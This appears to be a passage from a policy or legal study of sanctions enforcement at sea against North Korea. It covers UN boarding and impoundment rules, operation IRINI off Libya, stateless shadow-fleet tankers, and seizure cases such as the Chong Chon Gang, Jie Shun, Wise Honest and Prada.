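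In practice, the European Union's naval operation IRINI, the only regional force to use the authorisation, took a flag state's silence as consent but did not search a ship once its flag state refused. In November 2020 a German frigate asked Türkiye about the cargo ship *Roseline A*, waited several hours without an answer, then put soldiers aboard. They stopped the search when Türkiye objected. By May 2022 Türkiye had refused consent six times, while the operation had boarded 22 suspect ships and seized cargo from one, according to Libya Update's *Turkish ships refused inspection 6 times, says Operation IRINI* (2022). Türkiye later also refused an inspection of the *Matilde A*, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Türkiye Once Again Denies Request to Inspect Ship Bound for Libya*.

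The operation had modest results. It boarded 33 suspect ships and seized cargo three times between its launch in March 2020 and the end of June 2026 (EUNAVFOR MED IRINI, 2026). In the November 2025 debate on renewing the authorisation, Algeria's representative called the embargo "largely ineffective" and China's complained of poor transparency (United Nations, *Adopting resolution 2804 (2025), Security Council Renews Permission to Inspect Vessels*, 2025). We can't judge whether the inspections worked from the number of seizures alone, because some traders may have moved their arms to aircraft or to ships whose flag states protect them.

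The authorisation lapsed in late May 2026. Russia had abstained on every renewal since 2022, and China also abstained in 2025, when the Council twice renewed the measure for only six months, according to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). France and Greece, which were responsible for the text, then apparently chose not to seek another renewal. Libya Security Monitor's *Operation IRINI continues after UN mandate expires without extension request from EU* (2026) suggests that some in the EU wanted to free the operation from possible Russian interference. The operation continues until March 2029, but its work on the arms embargo is now limited to monitoring and reporting, according to Naval Today's *EU extends naval operation IRINI in Mediterranean* (2026).

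The Council still grants such powers in some places. On 30 November 2026 it unanimously renewed an authorisation for maritime interdiction against the Somali armed group Al-Shabaab for another year, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council renews mandate of expert panel assisting Al-Shabaab Sanctions Committee* (2026). China and Russia can evidently accept boarding powers in some cases. The Council's aim off Libya was to keep arms from militias and terrorist groups, and it told navies to consult the recognised government. Interdiction off Korea would target a nuclear-armed government, with American warships boarding ships close to China and Russia.

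| Rule | Ships covered | Flag state's role | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolutions 1874 and 2375 (North Korea) | Any ship, on reasonable grounds about its cargo | Must consent or send the ship to port | Not authorised |
| American draft of September 2017 | Ships on UN lists | None | "All necessary measures" |
| Resolution 2292 (Libya, 2016 to 2026) | Ships to or from Libya, on reasonable grounds about arms | Others must try to get its consent | "Commensurate" measures |
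| Article 110 of the law of the sea convention | Ships suspected of having no nationality | None, if no state confirms the flag | Boarding to check papers, then a search if suspicion remains |

### Getting an answer in hours

Because the North Korea rules depend on consent, states have put much of their practical effort into obtaining it before a ship gets away. The Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched in 2003, is the loosest of these efforts. More than 100 states have endorsed its principles, including South Korea, which joined the day after North Korea's nuclear test in May 2009. They agree to search suspect ships under their own flags and to seriously consider letting other states do so. They also hold exercises and exchange contacts, so that an officer who sights a suspect ship knows which office to call. The initiative creates no new right to board, and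 China has not joined.

The United States has gone further by signing bilateral boarding agreements with eleven flag states, starting with Liberia in 2004. The others are Antigua and Barbuda, the Bahamas, Belize, Croatia, Cyprus, Malta, the Marshall Islands, Mongolia, Panama, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. Because they accept foreign owners, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register over two-fifths of the world's merchant fleet by carrying capacity, so a few agreements can cover a large share of world shipping.

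The agreements name an office on each side to handle requests and set a time limit for a reply. Under the agreements with Liberia and the Marshall Islands, the flag state has two hours from the time it acknowledges a request. If it does not reply by then, the United States may treat its silence as permission to board. Croatia's agreement allows four hours and requires express consent for any boarding. The flag state generally keeps the first right to prosecute the crew and decide what happens to the ship, which makes it easier for a small country to agree.

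The 2005 protocol to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts against the Safety of Maritime Navigation, in force since 2010, offers something similar to a wider group of states. It makes it a crime to knowingly ship nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and certain related goods, by sea. Boarding still requires the flag state's consent, but when a state joins, it may declare that others can board its ships if it fails to answer within four hours of acknowledging a request, or it may give permission in advance for all such cases.

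The bilateral agreements and the protocol cover only weapons of mass destruction, the means of delivering them and related materials, so they could help a navy board a ship carrying missile parts but not one carrying coal or diesel. Most of the goods that the Council banned in 2016 and 2017 fall outside them. For those goods, the navy has to make an ordinary diplomatic request, and the flag state can take as long as it likes to answer.

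### Ships without a valid flag

Any warship may board a stateless vessel without consent, but that right may not be enough to stop the cargo. In December 2002, the Spanish navy boarded the *So San*, a freighter from North Korea that was showing no flag in the Arabian Sea, and found 15 Scud missiles under sacks of cement. Yemen had bought the missiles, and no rule of international law forbade the sale. The United States, which had asked for the boarding, let the delivery go ahead.

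A navy that found the same cargo today would have a better case for keeping it. North Korea is no longer allowed to export missiles, and paragraph 22 of resolution 2375 (2017) authorises and requires states to seize banned items "identified in inspections". The equivalent rule in the 2009 resolution applied only to inspections under that resolution's own procedures. The 2017 wording has no such limit, so it arguably covers goods found while checking a ship's nationality under Article 110. It does not authorise the navy to keep the ship, however.

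Boardings of this kind have become much more common since 2025, mostly against tankers carrying Russian, Iranian or Venezuelan oil. In September 2025, French forces boarded the *Boracay*, which was falsely claiming Benin's flag, and let it leave several days later. In December, the United States seized the *Skipper* off Venezuela, saying it was falsely flying Guyana's flag.

In March 2026, the EU gave operation IRINI the task of verifying flags. Its forces boarded the tanker *Nelsa* on 11 May and three more tankers by 20 July (The Maritime Executive, *EU Inspects Sanctioned Tanker as It Increases Pressure on Shadow Fleet*, 2026). By the end of August, they had boarded six (Schuler, *EU Forces Board Sixth Suspected Russian Shadow Fleet Tanker*, 2026). On 13 November, they boarded the *Midag*, found that its flag was false, and let the ship sail on (The Insider, *EU forces board Russian “shadow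 fleet” tanker*, 2026).

The EU has extended these checks to the Indian Ocean, with the same outcome. gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026) reports that EU forces boarded the sanctioned tanker *Soufia1* in the Arabian Sea, confirmed that it had no nationality, and then released it. The tanker could continue its voyage even though it had no flag state to protect it.

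Some national governments have been tougher. British marines boarded the Cameroon-flagged *Smyrtos* in the English Channel on 14 June, the country's first seizure of a shadow fleet tanker, according to The Maritime Executive's *Britain Seizes its First Shadow Fleet Tanker* (2026). American forces have also boarded stateless tankers in the Indian Ocean, including the *Davina*, which was carrying Iranian oil, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Forces Board Sanctioned Stateless Tanker Carrying Iranian Oil*.

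Governments disagree about what they may do after boarding a ship. The United States has long held that any state may apply its own laws to a stateless vessel, since no other state has a claim to it. Others think that a state needs a further link, such as a treaty or an offence against its own laws, before it may seize the ship or try the crew. The law of the sea convention doesn't mention seizing stateless ships, which supports the narrower view. The EU avoids the question by checking ships and then releasing them. Russia rejects even some of the milder actions, and President Putin called the French boarding of the *Boracay* piracy.

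The other dispute is about ships that acquire a new flag after a navy takes an interest in them. In December 2025 the American coast guard tried to stop the tanker *Bella 1* in the Caribbean, saying it had no valid flag. As the ship fled across the Atlantic, its crew painted a Russian flag on the hull and Russia registered it as the *Marinera*. American forces seized it in January 2026. Russia objected that no state may use force against a ship properly registered elsewhere. The convention forbids a ship to change its flag during a voyage, except after a real transfer of ownership or change of registry, so each side could cite this rule in its favor.

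EU forces boarded the *Sandhya*, which claimed to be registered in Cameroon, on 7 June 2026. By 1 July it was sailing under the Russian flag with a new name, according to The Maritime Executive. Pressure on false flags can therefore drive ships to a real flag state that will refuse every request to board. If a ship smuggling for North Korea did the same, a Russian refusal would be harder to overcome than a false Cameroonian flag, but Russia would then have a legal duty to send the ship to port.

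### The Kang Nam 1 and the M/V Light

The first test of the consent rule came within days of resolution 1874. The *Kang Nam 1*, a North Korean-flagged freighter, left Nampo on 17 June 2009, and American officials suspected it was taking arms to Myanmar. Boarding it at sea would have required North Korea's consent. The US government had said it would not board North Korean ships by force, and Valencia noted at the time that North Korea had repeatedly threatened to treat an interdiction as an act of war.

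The US Navy sent a destroyer, the *John S. McCain*, to follow the freighter *Kang Nam 1* down the Chinese coast. The freighter would probably need fuel on the way, and the new ban on refuelling suspect ships could have kept it from getting any. Singapore, a likely stop, said it would act appropriately if the ship came in. The *Kang Nam 1* turned round at the end of June and was back in North Korea by 6 July. The reason isn't publicly known. The destroyer, the fuel ban and the prospect of an inspection in port may all have contributed, and Myanmar may not have wanted to receive the ship while it was attracting international attention.

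The *M/V Light* made a similar voyage in May 2011, but this time the flag state cooperated. The ship had a North Korean crew and flew the flag of Belize, which had signed a boarding agreement with the United States in 2005. American officials believed the ship was carrying missile parts to Myanmar. Belize agreed to an inspection, and on 26 May the destroyer *McCampbell* caught up with the ship south of Shanghai. The master refused repeated American requests to board.

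The Navy followed the ship with help from aircraft but did not force its way aboard. Meanwhile, American officials urged South-East Asian governments, including Myanmar's, to inspect it if it came into port. A few days later the *M/V Light* also turned back and sailed home.

Belize's consent probably gave the Navy enough legal authority to board over the master's objection, because the flag state has jurisdiction over the ship and the American boarding agreements allow reasonable force as a last resort. The Americans seem to have held back because they worried about what might happen if armed sailors boarded a ship with a North Korean crew. Sanctions listing became a penalty for this kind of disobedience only in 2017.

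Neither ship delivered its cargo on those voyages, which was the immediate aim. But nobody opened the holds, so there is no proof that either carried banned goods. North Korea kept whatever was on board and could try again with another ship or a plane. An inspection in port would have given investigators serial numbers, shipping papers and perhaps the names of buyers, and officials could have seized anything illegal.

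### Is a rule based on consent toothless?

Critics of the consent rule can cite both voyages as evidence that the ships most likely to carry weapons are also the ones whose flag state or master is most likely to refuse consent. When a ship flies the North Korean flag, the inspecting state has to ask the suspected smuggler, North Korea, for permission. The penalties added in 2017 come too late to stop the cargo in question, and China or Russia can block them. In the critics' view, the American draft would have removed the main obstacle.

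The Libyan record makes that doubtful. The Council gave navies broad powers there and required them only to try to obtain consent. European navies still did not board Turkish ships when Türkiye refused, because they did not want to fight a NATO ally over a cargo ship. A navy facing a North Korean crew would have even more reason for caution, as the *M/V Light* case showed after Belize had consented to a boarding. A right to board without consent would probably have helped most against ships with weak flag states and no armed protection, but many of those states already consent or have agreed to answer requests within hours.

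One argument for requiring the flag state's consent is that it protects freedom of navigation. If any government could stop a foreign ship on its own suspicion, others would claim the same right against trade they disliked, and the United States, which depends on free passage for its navy and commerce, would have much to lose. A Security Council authorisation to board only listed ships would have been less dangerous. But states would still have disagreed about its limits, and one mistaken boarding of a Chinese or Russian ship could have ended cooperation on the sanctions.

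In 2009 Valencia proposed meeting some of these concerns by having ships under the UN flag carry out the inspections, while a neutral UN body assessed the intelligence and decided which vessels to stop. This would have taken the decision away from Washington and avoided a direct encounter between American and North Korean crews. It would also have needed ships, money and lasting agreement in the Council, whose members could not agree in 2024 to keep a small panel of investigators.

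The risk of an armed clash seems the better reason to keep the consent rule. The rule lets a determined master take his cargo home unopened, but forcing a boarding could get people killed and start a wider conflict over cargo that might turn out to be legal. The rule works best when the ship has to call at a port on its way, because officials there can search it without the flag state's permission. The EU's operation off Libya, EUNAVFOR MED IRINI, relied on ports more than on boardings. It reports that by July 2026 its forces had boarded 33 suspect ships at sea, while local authorities had carried out 82 of the 108 inspections of suspect ships it had recommended in EU ports.

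## Seizing ships and cargo: cases from 2009 to 2026

Paragraph 9 of UN Security Council resolution 2397, adopted in December 2017, requires member states to "seize, inspect, and freeze (impound) any vessel in their ports" if they have reasonable grounds to believe that it was involved in breaking the North Korea sanctions. Impounding a ship means holding it in port under legal authority.

The words "was involved" in paragraph 9 extend this duty to earlier voyages. A state must hold a tanker that pumped its diesel into a North Korean ship last month, even if the tanker arrives empty. The state can rely on satellite photographs or a sailor's statement and doesn't need to find banned goods on board.

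In its territorial sea, a state "may" impound such a ship but does not have to. The ship must also be "subject to its jurisdiction", and the paragraph does not specify whether that includes a foreign ship in innocent passage. A stateless ship is easier to impound, and so is one that has anchored without a good reason, because innocent passage has to be continuous.

### Release, disposal and claims

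After a ship has been impounded for six months, its flag state can ask the 1718 Committee to release it. The Committee may agree if it finds that adequate arrangements are in place to keep the ship from breaking the sanctions again. Any member of the Committee can block the release, so a ship may stay in port for a long time. The state holding the ship can presumably let it go if it decides it was wrong about the ship, because it no longer has reasonable grounds to hold it, but the resolution does not cover that case.

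Paragraph 12 makes release even harder. It requires each state to deregister any ship that it has reasonable grounds to believe was involved in violations, and it forbids other states to register that ship without the Committee's approval. A flag state that accepts the port state's evidence must therefore deregister the ship and can then hardly apply for its release as the flag state. If the ship's registration was false from the start, no government can apply.

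Separate rules cover the cargo. Resolution 2397, repeating resolution 2375, requires states to seize banned items and dispose of them, such as by destroying them, making them unusable, storing them, or transferring them to a third state. A state can destroy a crate of grenades much more easily than 25,000 tons of coal. The resolution does not list selling the goods, but it introduces its examples with "such as", so a sale may be allowed. It does not settle who would get the money.

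The Council also tried to protect states from lawsuits. In paragraph 21 of resolution 2397, it stressed the importance of ensuring that North Korea, anyone in North Korea, anyone on the sanctions list, and anyone claiming on their behalf cannot sue over a deal that the sanctions prevented. The paragraph opens with "Emphasizes", so each state still has to bar such claims in its own law. It also does not cover foreign shipowners who are not on the list, so a government that impounds the wrong ship may have to defend itself in court. Most of the ships in the later cases belonged to companies in places such as Hong Kong or the Marshall Islands.

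### Who pays

Resolution 2397 has no rule on who pays for holding a seized ship and its cargo. The state that seizes a ship has to provide a berth and guards, keep the ship from sinking or leaking oil, and store whatever it unloads. It can bill the owner, but the owner is often a shell company with no other assets. In many countries a port can ask a court to sell a ship over unpaid fees. But paragraph 9 only requires states to freeze the ship, and an old freighter with a sanctions record may sell for little more than scrap value.

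The insurance rules may add to the cost of impounding a ship. A shipowner's liability insurer normally covers costs such as removing a wreck or sending an abandoned crew home. But paragraph 11 forbids insurers to cover a ship if their government has reasonable grounds to believe it was involved in violations. The same test triggers impoundment, so an impounded ship may also lose the insurer most likely to pay these costs.

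Someone must also look after the crew of a seized ship. When Cambodia seized the tanker *Courageous* in 2020, a court charged all 16 sailors but let them live on the ship, which could not leave Cambodian waters, according to Radio Free Asia's *Cambodia Charges 16 Crewmembers Suspected of Violating North Korea Sanctions*. This spared Cambodia the cost of jailing them, but the crew had to depend for supplies on the local authorities or on an owner who was himself under investigation.

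These costs give countries a reason to turn a suspect ship away rather than impound it. A country that impounds a ship pays for a benefit that all countries share. Refusing entry costs almost nothing, and the Council requires it for many suspect ships anyway. Governments rarely explain why they did not seize a ship, so it is hard to tell how often cost is the reason.

### Arms under other cargo, 2009 to 2016

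The United Arab Emirates made one of the first large seizures under resolution 1874 in the summer of 2009. The *ANL Australia*, a Bahamian-flagged container ship, was carrying ten containers of North Korean arms to Iran. The containers held rocket-propelled grenades, detonators and ammunition, but the papers described the cargo as oil-drilling machinery. They had changed ships in China. Because the ship was in port, the Emirates did not need the Bahamas' consent. The Emirates kept the arms, told the 1718 Committee and let the ship go. The public record does not establish how officials knew which containers to open.

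Two more cases followed that year. In November, South African officials took parts for T-54 and T-55 tanks off the *Westerhever*, a ship heading for the Republic of the Congo. The exporter had declared them as bulldozer parts and packed them among sacks of rice. The container had passed through Port Klang, Malaysia's largest port, without anyone stopping it. The shipping company reportedly became suspicious and alerted the authorities.

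In December 2009, Thai officials acting on a US tip searched an Ilyushin-76 cargo plane that had stopped in Bangkok to refuel. They found about 35 tons of North Korean arms declared as oil-drilling equipment. Thailand kept the weapons, and in early 2010 dropped the charges against the crew and let them go home.

The *Chong Chon Gang* carried arms in the other direction. Panama stopped this North Korean-flagged freighter in July 2013 as it came from Cuba towards the Panama Canal. Panamanian officials said they had information that it was carrying drugs. They instead found 25 containers of military equipment under more than 200,000 bags of sugar, which weighed about 10,000 tons. The equipment weighed about 240 tons and included two MiG-21 fighters, engines for more, and parts of anti-aircraft missile systems.

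The crew resisted the search, and Panama needed many workers and many days to move the sugar. An official who opened the hatches and looked in would have seen only the declared cargo. A scanner built for containers would not have helped either, because the containers were at the bottom of the hold.

Cuba said the weapons were obsolete and that North Korea would repair and return them. The Panel of Experts rejected this defence because the Council's arms ban also covers maintenance. Panama released the ship and 32 of its 35 crew in February 2014, after the owner paid about $700,000 of a $1 million fine. A Panamanian court acquitted the three remaining officers that June. The fine helped cover Panama's costs, but it was a penalty under the canal's own rules, and the UN sanctions provided nothing similar.

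The case led investigators to the ship's operator, Ocean Maritime Management, and in 2016 the Council listed ships connected with that company. The Council removed five of them later that year, according to NK News' *UN removes 5 North Korea-linked ships from blacklist*, and had already removed others. A seizure in port can therefore lead investigators from one cargo to a whole fleet, though some of the ships may later be removed from the list.

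Egypt made an even larger find in August 2016. The *Jie Shun* had left North Korea under a Cambodian flag with a North Korean crew and 2,300 tons of iron ore. American intelligence had warned Egypt about the ship, and Egyptian officials intercepted it near the Suez Canal. Under the ore they found about 30,000 rocket-propelled grenades in wooden crates. The shipping papers listed them as parts for an underwater pump. Press reports the next year said the grenades were meant for Egypt's own arms industry, so part of the Egyptian government may have been the buyer.

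Egypt destroyed the grenades. The 1718 Committee did not ban the *Jie Shun* from ports until October 2017, more than a year later. Cambodia had sold its flag to foreign shipowners for years, but it closed that scheme shortly after Egypt found the grenades, as The Phnom Penh Post reports. The closure may have hindered smuggling more than the ban on the *Jie Shun* did, because many owners had used the Cambodian flag to hide their identities.

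### Oil and coal, 2017 to 2020

After the Security Council banned North Korea's coal exports and capped its oil imports, the cargo in a typical case was no longer hidden under other goods, and it had often left the ship before the seizure.

The *Lighthouse Winmore*, a Hong Kong-flagged tanker, loaded about 14,000 tons of refined oil in the South Korean port of Yeosu in October 2017. A Taiwanese company had chartered the tanker, whose papers listed Taiwan as its destination. On 19 October, it transferred 600 tons to a North Korean ship, the *Sam Jong 2*, in the East China Sea. When the tanker returned to Yeosu on 24 November, South Korean customs officers searched it and questioned the crew. South Korea and the United States had been exchanging intelligence on such transfers.

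South Korea detained the ship four weeks before the Council adopted paragraph 9. It relied on its own customs powers and on the Council's September ban on ship-to-ship transfers with North Korean vessels. The oil was gone, so South Korea could not use the rule on disposing of banned goods. Taiwan froze the assets of the businessman behind the charter.

Indonesia detained the North Korean bulk carrier *Wise Honest* near Balikpapan in April 2018 with about 25,000 tons of coal, worth about $3 million, still on board. The ship had also claimed registration in Sierra Leone. It had loaded the coal in March in Nampo, where a satellite photographed it, and had not broadcast its position since August 2017. It is not clear from public accounts whether Indonesia acted on a foreign tip or noticed on its own that the ship was not broadcasting. An Indonesian court convicted the captain of a shipping offence.

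Nobody wanted to pay for the ship or the cargo that Indonesia then held. An Indonesian court let a broker take the coal, which left on another ship in 2019, although the Council required Indonesia to seize and dispose of it. The United States took possession of the Wise Honest in May 2019. The South China Morning Post's *US seizes North Korean coal ship ‘Wise Honest’* reports that this was the first time the United States had seized a North Korean ship for breaking sanctions, and that the ship had also delivered heavy machinery to North Korea.

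The United States used civil forfeiture, a lawsuit against the property itself that lets a court transfer ownership to the government without convicting anyone. Prosecutors could bring the case in New York because the ship's operators had sent more than $750,000 through an American bank to pay for the coal shipment. Those payments broke American sanctions law regardless of where the ship was. The court ordered the forfeiture in October 2019, and the US government had the ship sold.

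Forfeiture solves several problems that paragraph 9 leaves open. It settles who owns the ship, allows a sale that can cover the costs, and does not depend on the Committee. But it requires a government willing to sue, a link between the case and its own laws, and a port state that will hand over the ship. The dollar payment provided the link here, and smugglers can avoid that link by paying in another currency.

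The *Courageous*, a 2,734-ton Cameroon-flagged tanker, went through the same process. It arrived off two uninhabited Cambodian islands on 27 February 2020 and anchored there. Baird Maritime's *Tanker suspected of North Korea sanctions violations seized in Cambodia* reports that police first became suspicious because it stayed for more than 24 hours. Radio Free Asia's *Cambodia Seizes Cameroonian Tanker That Violated North Korea Sanctions* reports that, according to a police spokesman, the crew had not asked the authorities for permission to dock in that time. It also reports that police accused the ship of violating resolutions 2375 and 2397 by transferring cargo to North Korean ships.

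The US Justice Department described the seizure differently, saying that Cambodia seized the tanker in accordance with a US warrant and that a Singaporean owned and operated it (Reuters, 2021). American investigators had satellite images from 2019 showing it beside a North Korean ship. The two accounts are compatible if the police noticed an idle tanker, checked its name, and found that the United States was already looking for it. In July 2021 a federal court in New York ordered the ship forfeited for deliveries at sea and directly to Nampo, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Oil Tanker Used to Violate Sanctions Against North Korea*.

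### The Prada and the latest cases

In March 2024, South Korea used its powers in the territorial sea to stop the *De Yi* off Yeosu. The Asia Business Daily's *Government Seizes Vessel Suspected of Violating North Korea Sanctions* describes a stateless 3,000-ton ship with 13 crew, which the authorities moved to an anchorage near Busan. TradeWinds reports that the ship's position signal gave its flag as Togo, but a shipping database listed the flag as unknown. The *De Yi* had taken coal from the North Korean freighter *Tok Song* at sea off Nampo. South Korea worked with the United States on the case, and later imposed its own sanctions on the *Tok Song* and on the Hong Kong company that owned the *De Yi*.

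South Korea did not seize another ship over the North Korea sanctions for two years. The *Prada*, a bulk carrier with a capacity of 17,400 tons, docked at Pyeongtaek on 21 March 2026, and the government announced in July that it had seized the ship. The Korea Times' *S. Korea seizes cargo vessel suspected of violating UN sanctions* (2026) reports that the authorities captured the ship and moved it to the port, but The Maritime Executive's *South Korea Confirms Detaining Vessel Smuggling for North Korea* reports that the reason it docked there is unclear.

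The ship had changed its identity several times. It sailed under China's flag as the *Hua Tai Shan* until 2020 and was called the *Sophia* until August 2024, according to Lee (2026). In 2025 it falsely claimed the flag of Guyana, and it now claims Tanzania's. Its owner is a shell company in the Marshall Islands, and its manager is in Hong Kong. It often broadcast false positions.

Investigators outside government had already gathered much of the evidence. The Open Source Centre, a British nonprofit that studies organised crime, published satellite images of the ship loading at Nampo in 2024 and tracked it and five other vessels to Chinese ports, where they unloaded the coal. South Korean officials said their own investigation began with intelligence about the ship's past violations. They have not reported finding any banned cargo on board in Pyeongtaek.

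South Korea described the seizure as a follow-up measure under the Council's resolutions. The official did not name a paragraph, but paragraph 9 fits best, because it applies to a ship in port and covers past voyages. It is less clear when the ship could be released. It has been in Pyeongtaek since March, but the six months may run only from the formal seizure. Tanzania would have to request the release, if the ship really is on its register. On 29 May, South Korea, the United States, the EU's diplomatic service and eight other countries asked the Committee to list the *Prada* and six other ships.

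Cambodia has also seized three ships carrying North Korean cargo, according to an American memorandum that became public on 2 December 2026. The Korea Herald's *Cambodia seized 3 vessels carrying N. Korean cargo* (2026) quotes the memorandum's one sentence on the subject. The memorandum does not give the ships' names, flags or cargo, or the dates of the seizures, which may predate 2026. The *Courageous* is probably not one of the three, since it carried oil to North Korea and the memorandum refers to goods from there. The legal basis for the seizures is not public, but paragraph 9 would cover the ships if they were in port or in Cambodian waters, and the disposal rule would cover banned cargo.

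The memorandum accompanied President Trump's decision of 20 November on which governments should lose American aid over human trafficking, and it explained why Cambodia should be exempt. Its account calls for some caution because the administration cited the seizures as a result of its security assistance and so had an interest in presenting them as a success, though it would have little reason to invent them. The previous year's decision, printed in the Federal Register's *Presidential Determination With Respect to the Efforts of Foreign Governments* (2025), also exempted Cambodia but did not mention ships, so it does not help to date the seizures.

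If the report is accurate, Cambodia's role has changed considerably. Ten years earlier, North Korean arms were travelling under its flag. The United States may have paid for part of the change through training and funding, in which case it bore some of the cost of enforcement.

| Ship or aircraft | Flag | Place and year | Banned goods | Concealment | What led officials to it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
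| *ANL Australia* | Bahamas | United Arab Emirates, 2009 | Ten containers of arms | Declared as drilling machinery | Not established | Arms seized, ship released |
| *Westerhever* | Not established here | South Africa, 2009 | Tank parts | Declared as bulldozer parts, packed with rice | Reported warning from the carrier | Parts seized |
| Ilyushin-76 | Georgia | Thailand, 2009 | 35 tons of arms | Declared as drilling equipment | American tip | Arms seized, crew released |
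| *Chong Chon Gang* | North Korea | Panama, 2013 | 240 tons of arms | Under sugar | Tip about drugs | Arms seized, owner fined, ship released |
| *Jie Shun* | Cambodia | Egypt, 2016 | 30,000 grenades | Under iron ore | American intelligence | Grenades destroyed, ship later listed |
| *Lighthouse Winmore* | Hong Kong | South Korea, 2017 | 600 tons of oil, already delivered | False destination | Shared intelligence | Ship impounded |
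| *Wise Honest* | North Korea | Indonesia, 2018 | 25,000 tons of coal | No position signal | Not established | US forfeiture of the ship; coal released |
| *Courageous* | Cameroon | Cambodia, 2020 | Oil, already delivered | Transfer at sea | Long stay at anchor; US warrant | US forfeiture |
| *De Yi* | None | South Korea, 2024 | Coal | Transfer at sea | Work with the United States | Ship seized, owner sanctioned |
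| *Prada* | Tanzania (claimed) | South Korea, 2026 | Coal and iron ore on earlier voyages | New names, false flag and signals | Intelligence on past voyages | Ship seized |
| Three unnamed ships | Not public | Cambodia, not public | North Korean cargo | Not public | Not public | Ships seized |

### Did intelligence or routine inspection find the goods?

People who work on sanctions often assume that officials find nearly all contraband through prior intelligence, not routine inspection, and the cases partly support this. The table has eleven cases, counting Cambodia's three ships as one. In five of them, officials had intelligence about the ship, aircraft or cargo before they acted: the Ilyushin-76, the *Jie Shun*, the *Lighthouse Winmore*, the *De Yi* and the *Prada*. Panama also acted on a tip about the *Chong Chon Gang*, though the tip was about drugs.

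The other five cases are less clear. A shipping company reportedly raised the alarm about the *Westerhever*, and Cambodian police say they noticed the *Courageous* because it sat at anchor. The reasons for searching the *ANL Australia*, the *Wise Honest* and Cambodia's three ships are not publicly known. So intelligence played a part in at least six of the eleven cases, and perhaps in nearly all. None of the eleven is known to have begun with an official opening a container or hatch as a routine check.

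The *Prada* also shows how little some routine inspections reveal. Chinese inspectors cited the ship for 20 deficiencies in November 2024, between two of the coal loadings at Nampo that satellites recorded, in September and December. Russian inspectors found 65 deficiencies a year later, which the operators took six days to clear. Both countries let the ship sail on. These were safety inspections, and the inspectors weren't looking for North Korean coal.

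Arithmetic explains much of the pattern. Suppose a port handles a million containers a year, ten of them hold contraband, and officials open 2 per cent at random. They will open 20,000 containers a year and find contraband once every five years on average, or one find per 100,000 containers opened. If they act on tips instead, and only one tip in ten is right, they will average one find per ten containers opened. When contraband is this rare, even poor intelligence is far more efficient than random inspection.

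However, the list includes only shipments that somebody caught and then made public, so it can't show what share of smuggling either method catches or how much smuggling inspections deter. It is therefore not enough evidence to conclude that routine inspection finds almost nothing.

The list also overrepresents seizures that drew publicity. A ship full of grenades makes the news, but a banned pump that a customs officer takes off a lorry may appear only in a report. The UN Panel of Experts' *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2019) mentions that the world's largest container line had unknowingly carried banned goods which states later seized, and few of those seizures became well known. If routine checks work anywhere, they probably work at Chinese customs offices, which handle most North Korean trade but publish little about what they stop.

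Governments may also misreport how they found a ship. A state that acted on a foreign tip may say its patrol found the ship by chance, either to protect the source or to avoid seeming to follow Washington's orders. It may also credit an ally with a discovery it made itself, especially if the ally pays for its coast guard. The Cambodian police account of the *Courageous* could be accurate, or it could leave out an earlier call from the Americans.

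Intelligence does not always lead to a seizure either. The UN Panel of Experts recorded that the United States had told the Committee of at least 148 illicit tanker deliveries to North Korean ports between January and 18 August 2018, and that Russia disputed the figure. Yet seizures of tankers remained rare. More information about most of these ships would not have been enough, because they stayed out of ports where a willing government could hold them.

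Inspection and intelligence also depend on each other. American analysts could tell Egypt which ship to stop, but inspectors still had to dig through the ore. In Panama the tip was wrong about the cargo, and officials found the weapons only because they kept unloading sugar. Seizures also produced new intelligence. By examining seized coal ships, the Panel learned that owners had tricked the International Maritime Organization into issuing new identity numbers for old vessels.

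Finally, nine of the eleven cases involved a whole ship or aircraft working for the smugglers, something large enough for a satellite or patrol to follow. Only the arms on the *ANL Australia* and the tank parts on the *Westerhever* travelled as ordinary container freight, on ships whose other customers had nothing to do with North Korea. A satellite could not have picked out those containers. The *Westerhever* case suggests that a shipping clerk who notices a doubtful document may sometimes be better placed than an intelligence agency to find such cargo.

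## Detecting ship-to-ship transfers and disguised ships

A ship banned from foreign ports can still meet another vessel offshore. The first worldwide port ban over North Korea took effect on 5 October 2017 and covered four ships that had carried prohibited goods, according to SBS's *UN slaps global port ban on ships for North Korea sanctions violations*. Such ships could no longer load diesel or unload coal in a foreign port, but they could do both at sea without customs papers. A foreign tanker that had supplied them could then return to port empty.

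The cap on refined oil gave smugglers a second reason to trade at sea. Governments must report sales under the cap to the 1718 Committee, and secret transfers avoid this reporting. By early 2019, the UN Panel of Experts had reported a "massive increase" in illegal ship-to-ship transfers of petroleum products and coal.

The UN Security Council had already banned many of these transfers in September 2017. Paragraph 11 of resolution 2375 requires every state to prohibit its nationals, its companies and ships flying its flag from engaging in ship-to-ship transfers with North Korean-flagged vessels. The ban covers any goods going to or from North Korea, so it applies even to diesel within the annual cap. It also forbids "facilitating" a transfer, which would include a broker arranging the meeting from an office.

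Paragraph 11 applies only if one of the ships flies the North Korean flag. If a tanker pumps its cargo into a Togo-flagged ship that North Koreans secretly control, paragraph 11 does not cover the transfer. The general ban on supplying oil "directly or indirectly" may still apply, but then a prosecutor has to show where the oil was going.

The duty in paragraph 11 also covers each state's own people and ships, not an area of sea. *We tracked a North Korean dark ship*, an article in The News Minute by three university researchers, says that states must stop North Korean ships from transferring oil in their exclusive economic zones. That seems to go too far, because paragraph 11 does not require a coastal state to police foreign ships there, and the law of the sea gives it no general power to do so.

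### How oil reaches North Korea by sea

C4ADS and RUSI's *Black Gold* (2021), by an American and a British research group, describes a supply chain of large "motherships", smaller feeder vessels and delivery vessels. The tankers in the study regularly loaded fuel in Taiwan's exclusive economic zone and waited in China's. A typical delivery has five stages, though smugglers may skip one or add another tanker:

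1. A trader buys diesel at a hub and declares an ordinary destination. The sale is lawful, and the seller can point to papers that do not mention North Korea, such as those of the *Lighthouse Winmore* in 2017.
2. A mothership takes the fuel out to sea and sells it to smaller tankers. Its owner can say that fishing boats and other vessels often buy fuel at sea, and that the buyer did not fly the North Korean flag.
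3. A smaller tanker carries the fuel north. Its crew may have only a set of coordinates and a code word, and its registered owner may be a shell company. They can say they didn't know who would meet them, but this is hard to believe if they have turned off the ship's position signal.
4. The tanker pumps the fuel into a North Korean ship, which paragraph 11 clearly forbids. The crew can claim ignorance only if the other ship hid its name and flag.
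5. The North Korean ship unloads at Nampo or another home port. Nobody there can claim ignorance, but nobody there is likely to face punishment either.
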